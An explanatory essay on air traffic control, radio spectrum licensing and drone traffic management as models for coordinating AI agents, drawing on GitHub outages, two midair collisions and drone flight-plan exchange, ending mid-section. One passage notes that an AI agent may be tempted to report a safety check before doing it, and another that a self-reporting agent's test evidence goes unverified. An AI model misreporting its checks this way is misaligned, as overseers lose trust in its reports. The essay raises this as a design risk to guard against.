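# Air traffic control and spectrum licensing as models for coordinating AI agents

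## The coordination problem and the three regimes

Air traffic control, radio spectrum licensing and drone traffic management let many independent parties share a resource without ruining it for each other. Each is an authorization regime, a set of rules and bodies that decides who may use the resource, when and on what conditions. People who build and govern AI agents have recently become interested in these regimes as models. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps, on behalf of a person or organisation. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an agent differs from a plain language model because it works in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and then plans again. Many of these actions are calls to online services that other people's agents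 are also using.

GitHub, the largest website for storing and reviewing software code, went down for 7 hours and 47 minutes on 17 August 2026. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) traces the start to a new traffic peak that one component in a data centre could not handle. GitHub's availability report for August (2026) gives the sequence of events. A helper program that carries traffic between services reached its limit on simultaneous requests and did not scale up. Requests backed up, several load balancers (the machines that spread incoming requests across servers) hit their network limits, and the login system that many GitHub products share began to fail. Client software that had received errors then resent its requests in a loop, which sharply increased the load on one internal login endpoint while engineers were trying to restore it. Service broadly recovered when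 engineers stopped the saturated load balancers and blocked the requests that were triggering the retries.

Neither account attributes that day's peak to AI agents, so the link has to come from other evidence. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) had roughly doubled since April, from 1.4 to 2.9 billion, and GitHub's availability report for May (2026) attributed the growth in traffic "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic work. In October 2025, GitHub had set out to increase its capacity tenfold. By February, according to *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026), it was designing for thirty times its scale at the time. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents drafted more than 40% of September's pull requests (proposals to change a project's code), up from 17% in March. That count includes only agents GitHub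 can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

Some of the trouble had other causes. GitHub thinks a botnet probably overloaded its search system on 27 April, and a mistaken routing change caused one of its nine incidents in May. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering, reasonably asked in its headline why the same AI load had not broken other vendors. Agents seem to account for much of the growth in load, but whether it causes an outage depends a good deal on how well the service has prepared.

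### Rivalry and externality

Economists call a resource rival when one party's use of it leaves less for everyone else. An externality is a cost that one party imposes on others but does not bear itself.

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second, and ten owners have agents that each send it 90. The total is 900, so no owner's requests cause another's to fail. If one owner doubles its traffic, the total rises to 990, which is still within capacity. If a second owner does the same, the total reaches 1,080 and the service is in overload, meaning that demand in a given period exceeds capacity. Eighty requests now fail every second, and if the service drops requests at random, the eight owners who changed nothing bear two thirds of the failures. If every failed request is sent again one second later, the number of retries grows by 80 each second. After a minute, the service receives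 about 5,800 requests a second and five in six fail, even though new demand exceeds capacity by only 8%.

So the degree of rivalry here depends on how much capacity is left. There is no rivalry while the service has capacity to spare, but it becomes severe soon after capacity runs out, so a service can go from seeming to need no rules to needing them badly within a week. The owner whose traffic pushes the total past capacity can't know this, because each owner sees only its own traffic.

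In a smaller incident at GitHub on 9 April 2026, one party's excess requests led to limits on everyone. GitHub limits how fast each installation of an app may send requests, but a bug applied a limit triggered by one installation to all users, according to the company's availability report for April 2026. About 84% of requests for new sessions with GitHub's coding agent were delayed, and the wait peaked at 54 minutes, compared with the normal 15 to 40 seconds. The fault was GitHub's own, but any service that cannot tell its users apart would also have to limit all of them when one sends too many requests.

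Airspace, radio frequencies and server capacity also differ from textbook commons such as fisheries and pastures in that use does not deplete them. They can become congested, but a block of air or a frequency is fully usable again as soon as the aircraft leaves or the transmitter stops. Agents can face depletion problems too. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a pool of prepaid service credit, topped up daily. No single agent gains by saving, so together they empty the pool well before the reset, and even the agents that used little stall. Reid and colleagues also cite GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models harvested a renewable resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. GovSim is weak evidence about how today's agents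 would behave on a crowded network, because it tested models that are now old and concerns depletion rather than congestion.

The argument about restraint carries over better. An organisation that configures its agents to limit their use of a shared resource falls behind competitors that don't, so Reid and colleagues conclude that the limits have to come from a framework that binds everyone. They cite older research on commons, which found that shared resources can survive with monitoring, enforceable quotas and sanctions that increase with the seriousness of the offence.

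Another option is to build more capacity. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* that GitHub added 4 million cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year. Even so, the available power limited how much hardware GitHub could install in its existing data centres. Aviation and radio can expand even less. Better equipment fits more flights into a given airspace and more data into a given band, but nobody can create more airspace or spectrum.

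### Airspace, spectrum and low-flying drones

In air traffic control, the shared resources are airspace and runway time. The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognises each state's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and national bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the Civil Aviation Authority in Britain make and enforce the rules there. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets common standards so that crews follow much the same procedures in each country. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. States write its standards into their own law and notify it where their rules differ. Controllers must maintain separation, a minimum vertical or horizontal distance between aircraft. If two aircraft come closer than that, it counts as a failure, even if both land safely and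 neither crew noticed. Delay is also a failure, though a much less serious one.

Radio regulation shares out the spectrum, the range of frequencies that can carry signals. Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same place at the same time can drown each other out, so the spectrum has to be divided by place and time as well as by frequency. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains a treaty called the Radio Regulations, which divides the spectrum into bands and states which kinds of service may use each, such as broadcasting, mobile phones, satellites or aviation. Governments renegotiate the treaty at conferences every three or four years. National regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States and Ofcom in Britain, then decide which companies and devices may transmit within their borders. They try to prevent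 harmful interference, which is a radio signal that seriously degrades or blocks another user's permitted service. They also worry about bands that somebody holds but hardly uses, which waste spectrum even though they cause no interference.

Drone traffic management (UTM, for "unmanned aircraft system traffic management") covers the air close to the ground, typically below about 400 feet (120 metres). The aviation authority still sets the rules, but it leaves daily coordination to private service suppliers, companies that plan and check drone flights for operators. The suppliers compete for customers but exchange flight data so that no two flights are planned for the same airspace at the same time. A drone in the path of a helicopter is a far worse failure than two overlapping flight plans.

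Existing air traffic controllers would have struggled to manage small drones. Controllers work mainly by talking to pilots. They watch a screen, give instructions by radio, hear the pilots repeat them, and can each manage perhaps a dozen or two aircraft at once. A small drone has no pilot on board to answer, often flies too low for radar to detect, and may take off at a few minutes' notice for a flight that lasts only a few minutes. A delivery company might want hundreds of such flights a day over one suburb. Controllers also provide no service in much of the low airspace where drones fly. From the mid-2010s, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration therefore worked out a design in which software systems exchange messages with each other and people handle exceptions. Of the three regimes, this one most closely resembles a world of AI agents in form, but it is also the youngest and has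 the shortest record to judge it by.

### How much authority the agents share

All three regimes assume a body with the authority to make rules for everyone. AI agents are subject to such a body in some places but not others, and Reid and colleagues built their analysis around that variation. Their report, which they wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, was issued by the department in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. It sorts deployments into governance tiers by the minimum common authority that binds any two interacting agents.

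Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent in the system and can change any of them, as when a company's help-desk agent passes a request to its booking agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either agree among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents. Open environments have no central authority, and any common rules are voluntary standards. Nobody vouches for the counterparties an agent meets there, so a sensible owner distrusts them by default and verifies everything.

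In this classification, GitHub belongs to the federated tier because its agents have many different owners and the platform's terms bind them all. National airspace and spectrum also belong there, and their common rules have the force of law. The open web has no equivalent of the aviation authority, so anyone who wants to borrow a mechanism from aviation has to say first who would run it.

An organisation can be mistaken about its own tier. A firm may design a customer-service agent on the assumption that people will use it, but Reid and colleagues warn that once a customer sends their own agent, the firm only partly governs the resulting system. Their industry interviews also suggest that, as of mid-2026, few organisations connect agents to each other on purpose. When agents do interact, it is usually through shared documents, calendars and codebases. If so, the practical problem for now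 is more how agents should share the resources they all use, which the older regimes were built to address, than how they should negotiate.

### From the image to the mechanism

Trade writing about agents already often compares coordinating them to air traffic control. Airia's *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Need a Traffic Controller* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells software for managing agents, likens uncoordinated agents to pilots at a major airport who take off when they feel ready and claim runways first come, first served. It compares two agents overwriting the same customer record to a mid-air collision, and a jam at a shared AI model to a runway queue. According to the post, a coordinating platform should keep a register of agents, route work, lock records, and halt any agent that misbehaves.

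Like most writing of this sort, it doesn't develop the analogy. Airia's agents all work for one enterprise, so they are under singular governance, where an owner can order a change. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, direct the crews of rival airlines. The picture of the airport is also not quite right, because most public airports in the United States have no control tower. Pilots there announce their positions on a common frequency and settle the landing order among themselves, under published rules. Aviation uses central control only in some places, and it is useful to know what determines where.

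Four questions help clarify that for any mechanism in any of the regimes: what it allocates, who decides, what information the decision needs, and what happens to those who disobey.

GitHub's rate limit, which allocates requests per period of time, is a convenient test case. GitHub alone decides the allocation, mostly by automatic rule. On 26 August, however, its engineers had to throttle incoming work by hand because, as GitHub acknowledges, the database involved had no automatic breaker, and they set the throttles slightly too high at first. To apply the limit, GitHub needs to know which installation sent each request, and the bug of 9 April lost that information. A service can refuse requests that exceed the limit, but refusal has almost no consequence for the sender, and badly written software simply retries. The clients that hammered the login system on 17 August did so because of a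 bug, not deliberate disobedience, and continued until engineers blocked their requests.

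## Clearances from a controller, and collision avoidance on board

GitHub's rate limit only counts requests. An air traffic controller has the harder job of comparing each movement with the others before allowing it. In controlled airspace, a crew flying by instruments needs a clearance before it changes course or height. A clearance is a controller's permission to follow a stated route or manoeuvre. It allocates a particular piece of air, or a runway, to one aircraft until the next instruction.

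### One flight, step by step

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, left Wichita for Reagan National Airport in Washington on the evening of 29 January 2025. The flight was ordinary until the last few minutes. It collided with an army helicopter just short of the runway. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), documents the flight almost second by second.

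The airline files a flight plan before such a flight departs. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes the plan for a cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels. The plan listed the departure airport and time, a cruising speed of 463 knots, a cruising height of 36,000 feet, the route, an expected flight time of 1 hour 11 minutes, and Cologne as the alternative airport. A flight plan is only a request. Controllers use it to know what to expect, but the crew still needs clearance for each stage.

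Controllers issue those clearances piece by piece. When the Bergamo flight first called the control centre in Zurich, at 26,000 feet, the controller cleared it to fly straight to a radio beacon and climb to 32,000 feet. The captain asked for 36,000 feet, and the controller agreed about four minutes later. Crews repeat each clearance aloud, including the numbers, while the controller listens for mistakes. This readback takes a few seconds of radio time and catches mishearings early enough to correct them.

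Each controller is responsible for one sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries. Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the two controllers agree where and at what height it will cross, and then the first controller tells the crew to switch to the second controller's radio frequency. At 20:39, the controllers who handle approaches to the Washington airports cleared flight 5342 towards runway 1. Four minutes later, the first officer called the tower, which controls the runways.

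The tower controller asked whether the crew could land on runway 33 instead, because he wanted wider gaps between arrivals so that waiting aircraft could take off. The captain was reluctant, but the first officer confirmed that they had the landing figures for that runway, and they accepted. The controller told them to circle to runway 33 and cleared them to land, and the crew read the clearance back. Asking rather than ordering made sense because the crew, unlike the controller, knew what the aircraft could do.

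### Separation, and why airspace has sectors

Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. In the British course for new controllers, the minimums are 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). The minimums vary with the airspace. Around Reagan National, they are 1.5 miles or 500 feet between an airliner and a helicopter flying by sight, according to testimony to Congress by the safety board's chairwoman (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

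Controllers must do more than maintain the minimum separation from moment to moment, because two aircraft that meet head-on at 463 knots each close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds. They therefore learn to "ensure" separation, which means issuing clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if nobody gave another instruction. Suppose a pilot wants to climb through 30,000 feet, where another aircraft is crossing ahead. The controller can ensure separation by clearing the climb only to 29,000 feet. If the controller instead clears it to 35,000 feet, expecting the aircraft to get through in time, a slow climb or a late response from the pilot could bring the two together.

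To do this, the controller has to know each aircraft's position, height and current clearance, how fast it can climb and turn, the wind, and what the next sector's controller expects. That is a lot to keep in mind, which is why airspace is divided into sectors.

A conflict involves two aircraft, so n aircraft have n(n − 1)/2 possible conflicts, one for each pair. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, while 1,000 make 499,500. If the 1,000 aircraft are divided among 50 sectors, with 20 in each, there are only 9,500 pairs to check within sectors, about a fiftieth of the total. The other 490,000 pairs can be ignored only because aircraft in different sectors are mostly too far apart to meet. Hand-offs deal with the exceptions, which are near sector boundaries.

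The pair count matters more for people than for computers, which could check half a million pairs in a fraction of a second. For software, the hard part is choosing how to resolve a conflict. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees and can choose from about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That gives 72 × 20 = 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for a pair, and any of them may create a conflict with a third aircraft.

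### What limits a sector

A controller's attention usually limits how many aircraft a sector can handle before the available airspace does. In the 20 minutes before the Washington collision, the tower controller was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft at once. He told investigators that he felt "a little overwhelmed" at one point when there were ten. Homendy counts 29 transmissions between him and the aircraft in the last two minutes, or about one every four seconds. Only one person can speak on a frequency at a time. The safety board cites research in which expert tower controllers took, on average, between 14 and 204 seconds to notice an abnormal event, depending on the event.

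How much a second controller reduces the work depends on how it is divided. That evening one controller was covering two positions, one for airplanes and one for helicopters. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs. With a second controller, one person would have had 7 airplanes (21 pairs) and the other 5 helicopters (10 pairs), but they would still have had to coordinate on the 35 pairs of one airplane and one helicopter in the same small airspace. Some controllers at the tower preferred the combined position for this reason. The safety board still concluded that the positions should have been separate given the traffic, since a helicopter controller might have noticed the conflict earlier. That seems right, but dividing the work by place would have reduced it more than dividing it by type of aircraft.

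When further division brings too many hand-offs, the remaining option is to let fewer aircraft in, usually by delaying flights before departure.

### AI agents in the controller's seat

Existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but no system in operation makes the controller's decisions, according to Carvell and colleagues. They work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs air traffic control over most of Britain. They say earlier research simplified the task to suit the technology, so they tested their AI agents on the syllabus that NATS uses for human trainees.

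The trainees' basic course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The team rebuilt the exercises in its own simulator. Developers could use the practice exercises freely, but the three half-hour examination exercises stayed hidden from the agents. NATS instructors watched each run and wrote reports, and a certified assessor then graded each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agents sent commands directly to the simulator, so the tests left out radio communication and the human factors that trainees must also master.

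The team tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths by trial and variation. In January 2025, Falcon passed only coordination, which means delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed, and Hawk passed none of the areas tested. After its developers revised the rules, Hawk passed controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025, but it still failed safety.

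Hawk failed even though neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the minimum. Assessors marked it down for one unsafe clearance and for six cases in which it had not ensured separation, so the aircraft had stayed apart partly by luck. Both agents would have received full marks on a test that counted only collisions, or even breaches of the minimum. Tests of a coordinator for AI agents could miss unsafe decisions in the same way if they counted only bad outcomes.

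The grades are somewhat noisy. When at least seven instructors independently marked the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees, which suggests that the method is fair to both. The results come from two hand-built prototypes from 2025, so they don't show the limits of what newer AI models could do.

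Kent and colleagues describe a third Bluebird agent, Mallard, which tries to address the weakness in safety. Before issuing a clearance, it simulates the next hour of traffic under different winds and slow pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes without radio contact, in which every aircraft continues on its last clearance. If a conflict appears, Mallard tries a standard remedy on the two aircraft concerned, simulates the whole sector again, and backtracks if the remedy has caused a new conflict. To keep the search manageable, it assumes that aircraft follow fixed lanes, with parallel ones 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so it can choose among a few lanes and heights rather than any heading. The results so far are preliminary and come from simplified scenarios. Lanes are probably the part most worth borrowing for AI agents, because a coordinator's job is much easier if it can allocate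 the resource from a short list of options known not to clash.

### Collision avoidance on board

Airliners also have a last layer of protection that doesn't depend on the controller. Since 2003, international rules have required large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay in each reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its height. TCAS uses the changes in distance and height to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

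If both aircraft have TCAS II, their manoeuvres have to be opposite. If the unit on aircraft A selects an advisory first, and it selects a climb, it sends aircraft B a message that rules out a climb for B, so B's unit selects a descent. Occasionally both units select the same direction at the same moment. Each transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the higher address then reverses its selection. This works without negotiation or a third party because the only choice is between up and down and a fixed rule breaks ties.

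TCAS has no information about clearances, so it can issue an advisory when an aircraft climbs quickly towards a height 1,000 feet below another, even if its controller has cleared it to level off there. Crews and controllers regard many such advisories as a nuisance. The successor, ACAS X, replaces fixed rules with a probabilistic model of where each aircraft may go, and it also uses the position and velocity that aircraft broadcast. Safety studies by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cited by the NTSB, indicated that the version for airliners improved safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts. Its technical standard was complete in 2018, but no airline was using it as of January 2026. Europe did not recognise the standard until March 2025, and no regulation requires anyone to switch. Designers of coordination protocols for AI agents should likewise expect the first widely adopted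 version to stay in use for a long time.

### Two authorities over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo flight from Bergamo with two pilots on board collided with a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. They collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, in airspace that Zurich controlled. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years during quiet nights. He noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation, and told the Tupolev to descend.

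Moments later, 36 seconds before the collision, TCAS advised the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew continued to obey the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Boeing's pilots reported their descent to Zurich only 13 seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

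The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the same source of instructions. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory as the immediate causes. Among the systemic causes, it listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS from international bodies, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines.

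Regulators have since settled that a crew follows a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, and that a controller who learns of one stops instructing that aircraft until the conflict is over. Engineers also improved the logic for reversing an advisory in mid-encounter in Version 7.1 of TCAS II, the subject of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the new logic covers cases in which one aircraft moves against its own advisory, as the Tupolev did.

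A designer who gives AI agents both a coordinator and a local safety check needs an equally clear rule about which one prevails. The coordinator also needs to be notified immediately when the local check has overridden it, or it will keep issuing instructions for a situation that no longer exists.

### Separation by eye over Washington

The crews at Überlingen had too many instructions, whereas the controller at Washington had handed one of the pilots the task of keeping the aircraft apart. Under this arrangement, called "visual separation", a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it, and no minimum distance then applies. The tower at Reagan National relied heavily on visual separation because the normal minimum distances would often have forced helicopters to wait or airliners to abandon their landings.

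About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about flight 5342, then 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot replied almost immediately that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved. But five airplanes were approaching in the dark, and they all looked like points of light near the horizon. The safety board concluded that the instructor pilot had not positively identified flight 5342 and was probably looking at the wrong aircraft. Because of poor reception, the crew also didn't hear the word "circling", which would have suggested that the airliner was about to turn across their path.

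Twenty seconds before impact, the controller again asked whether the crew had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. As he said this, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the key words. The instructor pilot replied only that he had an aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation, which the controller again approved. A full readback would have included the instruction to pass behind, so its absence was a clue that the message had not arrived, but the controller was busy and the answer sounded like the one he expected.

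The alarms did not help much either. A conflict alert activated in the tower 26 seconds before the collision, but such alerts were routine: in the previous half hour, one could be heard on recordings in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. On the airliner, TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, but crews are taught not to act on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS could not issue a resolution advisory because it suppresses them below 900 feet during descent. That limit dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground set off false advisories. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. In simulations of the accident, ACAS X with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%.

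All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB listed the FAA's conduct first among the causes. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to review the route or act on warnings, and ran a system that relied too much on visual separation. The board also named the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the airliner, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how far off their altimeters could be.

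Any overloaded coordinator is tempted to stop checking for conflicts and accept a participant's word that it has checked, because this kind of delegation works nearly every time. Controllers and pilots around Washington came to treat "traffic in sight" as the phrase that kept traffic moving, and some pilots said it before they had found the other aircraft. An AI agent has the same incentive to report a check before doing it if the report gets it permission faster.

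### A tower for code

Software development offers a small-scale test of how well clearances transfer to AI agents. Several agents may edit one repository at once, each on its own branch (a separate line of changes), and all the changes must eventually go into the main branch. A small open-source project's specification for this, *ATC (Air Traffic Control)*, uses terms from aviation. Each change is a "craft" with a "flight plan" of milestones. The agent in charge reports each milestone to a "tower" with evidence, runs a "landing checklist" of tests, and asks for clearance to land, meaning to merge.

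The tower confirms that it has a report for every milestone and places the craft in a queue, which is first come, first served by default. It then checks that the branch is up to date with the main branch and merges it. If the checklist fails or the merge produces a conflict, the craft makes a "go-around", in which the agent fixes the problem and tries again. After repeated failures, the change returns to the design stage with a log of everything that happened. Agents that share a branch must read back a transfer of control before the new holder may edit.

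The project is a design and doesn't show that towers for code work well, but its main idea is sound. Only one merge at a time can use the main branch, just as only one plane at a time can use a runway. The queue also handles possible clashes between branches better than sectors do. Twenty branches make 190 pairs that might clash, but each branch needs testing only against the main branch, which already contains every earlier merge. Twenty merges therefore need 20 test runs if only the branch at the front of the queue is tested. Retesting every waiting branch after each merge would take 20 + 19 + ... + 1 = 210 runs.

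Separation is harder to define for code. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, reports a conflict when two branches alter the same lines. But if one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program breaks. Only a test of the combined code would reveal the problem. The specification's merge steps check that the branch is up to date but don't rerun the tests after an update, so anyone who adopts the scheme should add that step.

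A second gap resembles the problem with the helicopter crew's reports. The agent that wants to merge runs its own checklist and supplies its own evidence, and the tower checks only that the reports exist. This is easy to fix because code can be inspected, unlike a pilot's view from the cockpit. The tower can run the tests itself or leave them to a separate service that the agent cannot alter.

Code also has a simple equivalent of TCAS. By default, Git rejects an upload that would overwrite changes the sender doesn't yet have. The check needs no coordinator and no information about anyone's plans. If a coordinator has approved the upload, the check still clearly takes precedence, since a rejected upload fails.

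### When one controller is enough

A single tower suits code because three conditions hold. One owner controls the repository and can give only the tower the right to merge, so agents cannot bypass it. The resource is bounded, so the tower has a complete list of waiting changes. Tests can settle most conflicts within minutes. Other resources inside a company also meet these conditions, such as a production database or a set of machines that run large jobs. In these cases the coordinator may not need to be an AI agent, because keeping a queue, checking reports and merging require little judgement, and an ordinary program would do them more predictably.

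Even then, the tower can become a bottleneck. If the tests take ten minutes and run one at a time, it can merge at most 144 changes a day. If the agents produce 200 a day, the backlog grows by 56 every day. The owner can test several changes together, but when a batch fails, someone has to find which change caused the failure. The owner can also divide the repository into parts with a tower each, like airspace sectors. This saves effort only if few changes cross the boundaries. A change to a component that every part uses would need clearance from every tower.

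The danger of depending on one controller varies with the resource. If a code tower stops working, merges stop and the branches wait, which does little harm for an hour or two. Aircraft can't wait, so controllers try to issue clearances that remain safe if contact is lost. Agents halfway through moving money or operating machinery are more like aircraft. Their coordinator should pass the test that Mallard's designers set, in which everyone keeps following the last instruction for a while and nothing collides.

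A faulty controller poses a different danger from a silent one, because everyone follows its mistaken instructions. The Zurich controller was working alone, so no colleague was there to notice what he had missed. An independent check on the controller's decisions reduces this risk, as long as it doesn't tend to miss the same problems. A second copy of the same AI model, given the same information, would probably miss them too.

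The condition that most often fails outside a company is that all the agents have one owner. Rival airlines have a controller backed by the state's authority, but two firms whose agents compete for the same hotel rooms or computing time do not, and neither would let the other take that role.

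## Shared flight plans among competing drone services

Wing and Flytrex compete for drone delivery customers in the suburbs of Dallas, and some of their routes cross. Their computers compare flight plans before take-off and reject any that overlap. No controller directs either company's flights, and each company keeps its own software and makes its own decisions.

### Who does what

A company that flies drones (an operator) can act as its own service supplier, as Wing and the delivery company Zipline do. ANRA Technologies sells the service to others, including the delivery company Manna and the police in Arlington, Texas, according to *One year on*, Butterworth-Hayes's account of the American system's first year.

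The aviation authority approves the suppliers and decides which flights have priority, but it doesn't clear individual flights. Officials call this arrangement "federated." The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* explains that the word means cooperative and doesn't refer to the federal government.

The design also includes a gateway for the regulator, called the Flight Information Management System. The gateway controls who may join the network, audits what they do and gives the regulator access to flight data. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes a field test in 2022 and 2023 that connected the gateway to six suppliers. However, CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, reports in its article *Scaling up drone operations* that the commercial network in Dallas started without depending on any government service. The gateway therefore has much less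 of a track record than the rest of the design.

The last component is the discovery and synchronization service, which works as a directory. For each current plan, it lists the approximate location, the times and the address of the supplier managing it. A supplier uses the directory to find which competitors have plans nearby, then asks those competitors for the details. Without it, each of 15 suppliers would have to ask the other 14 about every flight, and most of the answers would be empty. InterUSS, an open-source project of the Linux Foundation, maintains a version of this software. According to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the service does not store or process flight details.

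### Filing a plan

ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, set the rules for the exchange in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548-21.

The supplier first draws up an operational intent, which is a drone flight plan stated as blocks of airspace. Each block has a start time, before which the drone may not enter, and an end time, by which it must leave. The supplier makes the blocks large enough to allow for errors in navigation and steering, and adds time for wind or a late departure.

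Smaller blocks waste less airspace. Suppose a drone flies 6 kilometres in five minutes, and its supplier adds a margin of 30 seconds at each end. A single block would reserve all 6 kilometres for six minutes. If the supplier divides the route into ten blocks of 600 metres, the drone crosses each one in 30 seconds, so each reservation lasts only a minute and a half. The total reservation falls from 36 kilometre-minutes to 9. But every other supplier then has more blocks to compare with its own plans, so the standard limits how complex a plan may be.

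Suppliers could have exchanged routes instead of blocks, but to leave enough room, each would have needed to know how accurately every competitor's drones fly. With blocks, only the drone's own supplier needs to know that. A competitor learns which airspace to avoid and when, and so roughly where and when the drone will fly, which is commercially useful information for a delivery company. It learns nothing about the aircraft, the cargo or the planning software.

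Next, the supplier asks the directory which other plans are nearby. The directory divides the map into grid cells and returns every plan in the same cells. This method never misses a real overlap, but it sometimes returns plans that are only close. The supplier then fetches the exact blocks for those plans from the suppliers that manage them.

The supplier compares the blocks of airspace in its own plan with those in other suppliers' plans. Two plans conflict if a block in one shares any point with a block in the other and their times overlap. A lower-priority plan has to avoid a higher-priority one. The regulator decides whether plans of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, the plan filed first stays as it is and the later one has to change. ASTM deliberately leaves suppliers to choose how to look for another route or time.

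Finally, the supplier submits the plan to the directory, together with the version numbers of all the nearby plans it has fetched. A plan's version number changes whenever the plan does. The directory accepts the submission only if the list is complete and current. Otherwise it rejects the submission and returns the plans that the supplier missed. InterUSS's automated tests check this by leaving out a version number and confirming that the submission fails.

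Suppose supplier A starts a check and finds two plans nearby. While A is comparing blocks, supplier B files a third plan in the same cells. A then submits its plan with the version numbers of the first two, and the directory rejects it because the third is missing. A fetches B's plan and compares again. If there is no overlap, A resubmits the same flight with all three version numbers. If B's plan overlaps, A has to find another route, even though A started first.

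Programmers call this method optimistic concurrency control. Suppliers plan without reserving the area, and the system checks at the end whether anything has changed. Git checks for out-of-date uploads in the same way. The alternative is a lock, which keeps everyone else out of the area until the supplier has finished. Locks prevent wasted work, but a supplier whose software crashed while holding one would block its competitors.

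The version numbers show that a supplier had the current plans, but not that it compared them correctly. The directory can't check the comparison either, because it doesn't hold the exact blocks. The network therefore depends on testing each supplier's software before that supplier joins.

### How much safety the plans provide

ASTM estimates that checking plans this way makes collisions between drones about a hundred to a thousand times less likely. It bases this estimate on a safety analysis that relies on assumptions, not on accident records, and notes that the result depends heavily on how many drones take part and how often they leave their blocks.

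Sharing flight plans can prevent a collision only if both drones take part. If 90% of drones participate and any two drones are equally likely to meet, both will be in the system in only 81% of encounters. The exchange can't prevent collisions in the other 19%, so it reduces the total about fivefold at most. A hundredfold reduction would require about 99.5% of drones to participate. A voluntary scheme might work well among a few large delivery companies but give little protection where many hobbyists fly.

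The plans don't protect crewed aircraft either. The FAA requires every drone operator to have another way to avoid them, such as human observers or a system that detects aircraft. A drone can also leave its blocks because of wind or a fault. Its supplier then adds new blocks where the drone might go and notifies its neighbours. It doesn't check for overlaps first, because the others need to know where the drone is going more than they need an agreed plan.

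### Many plans at once

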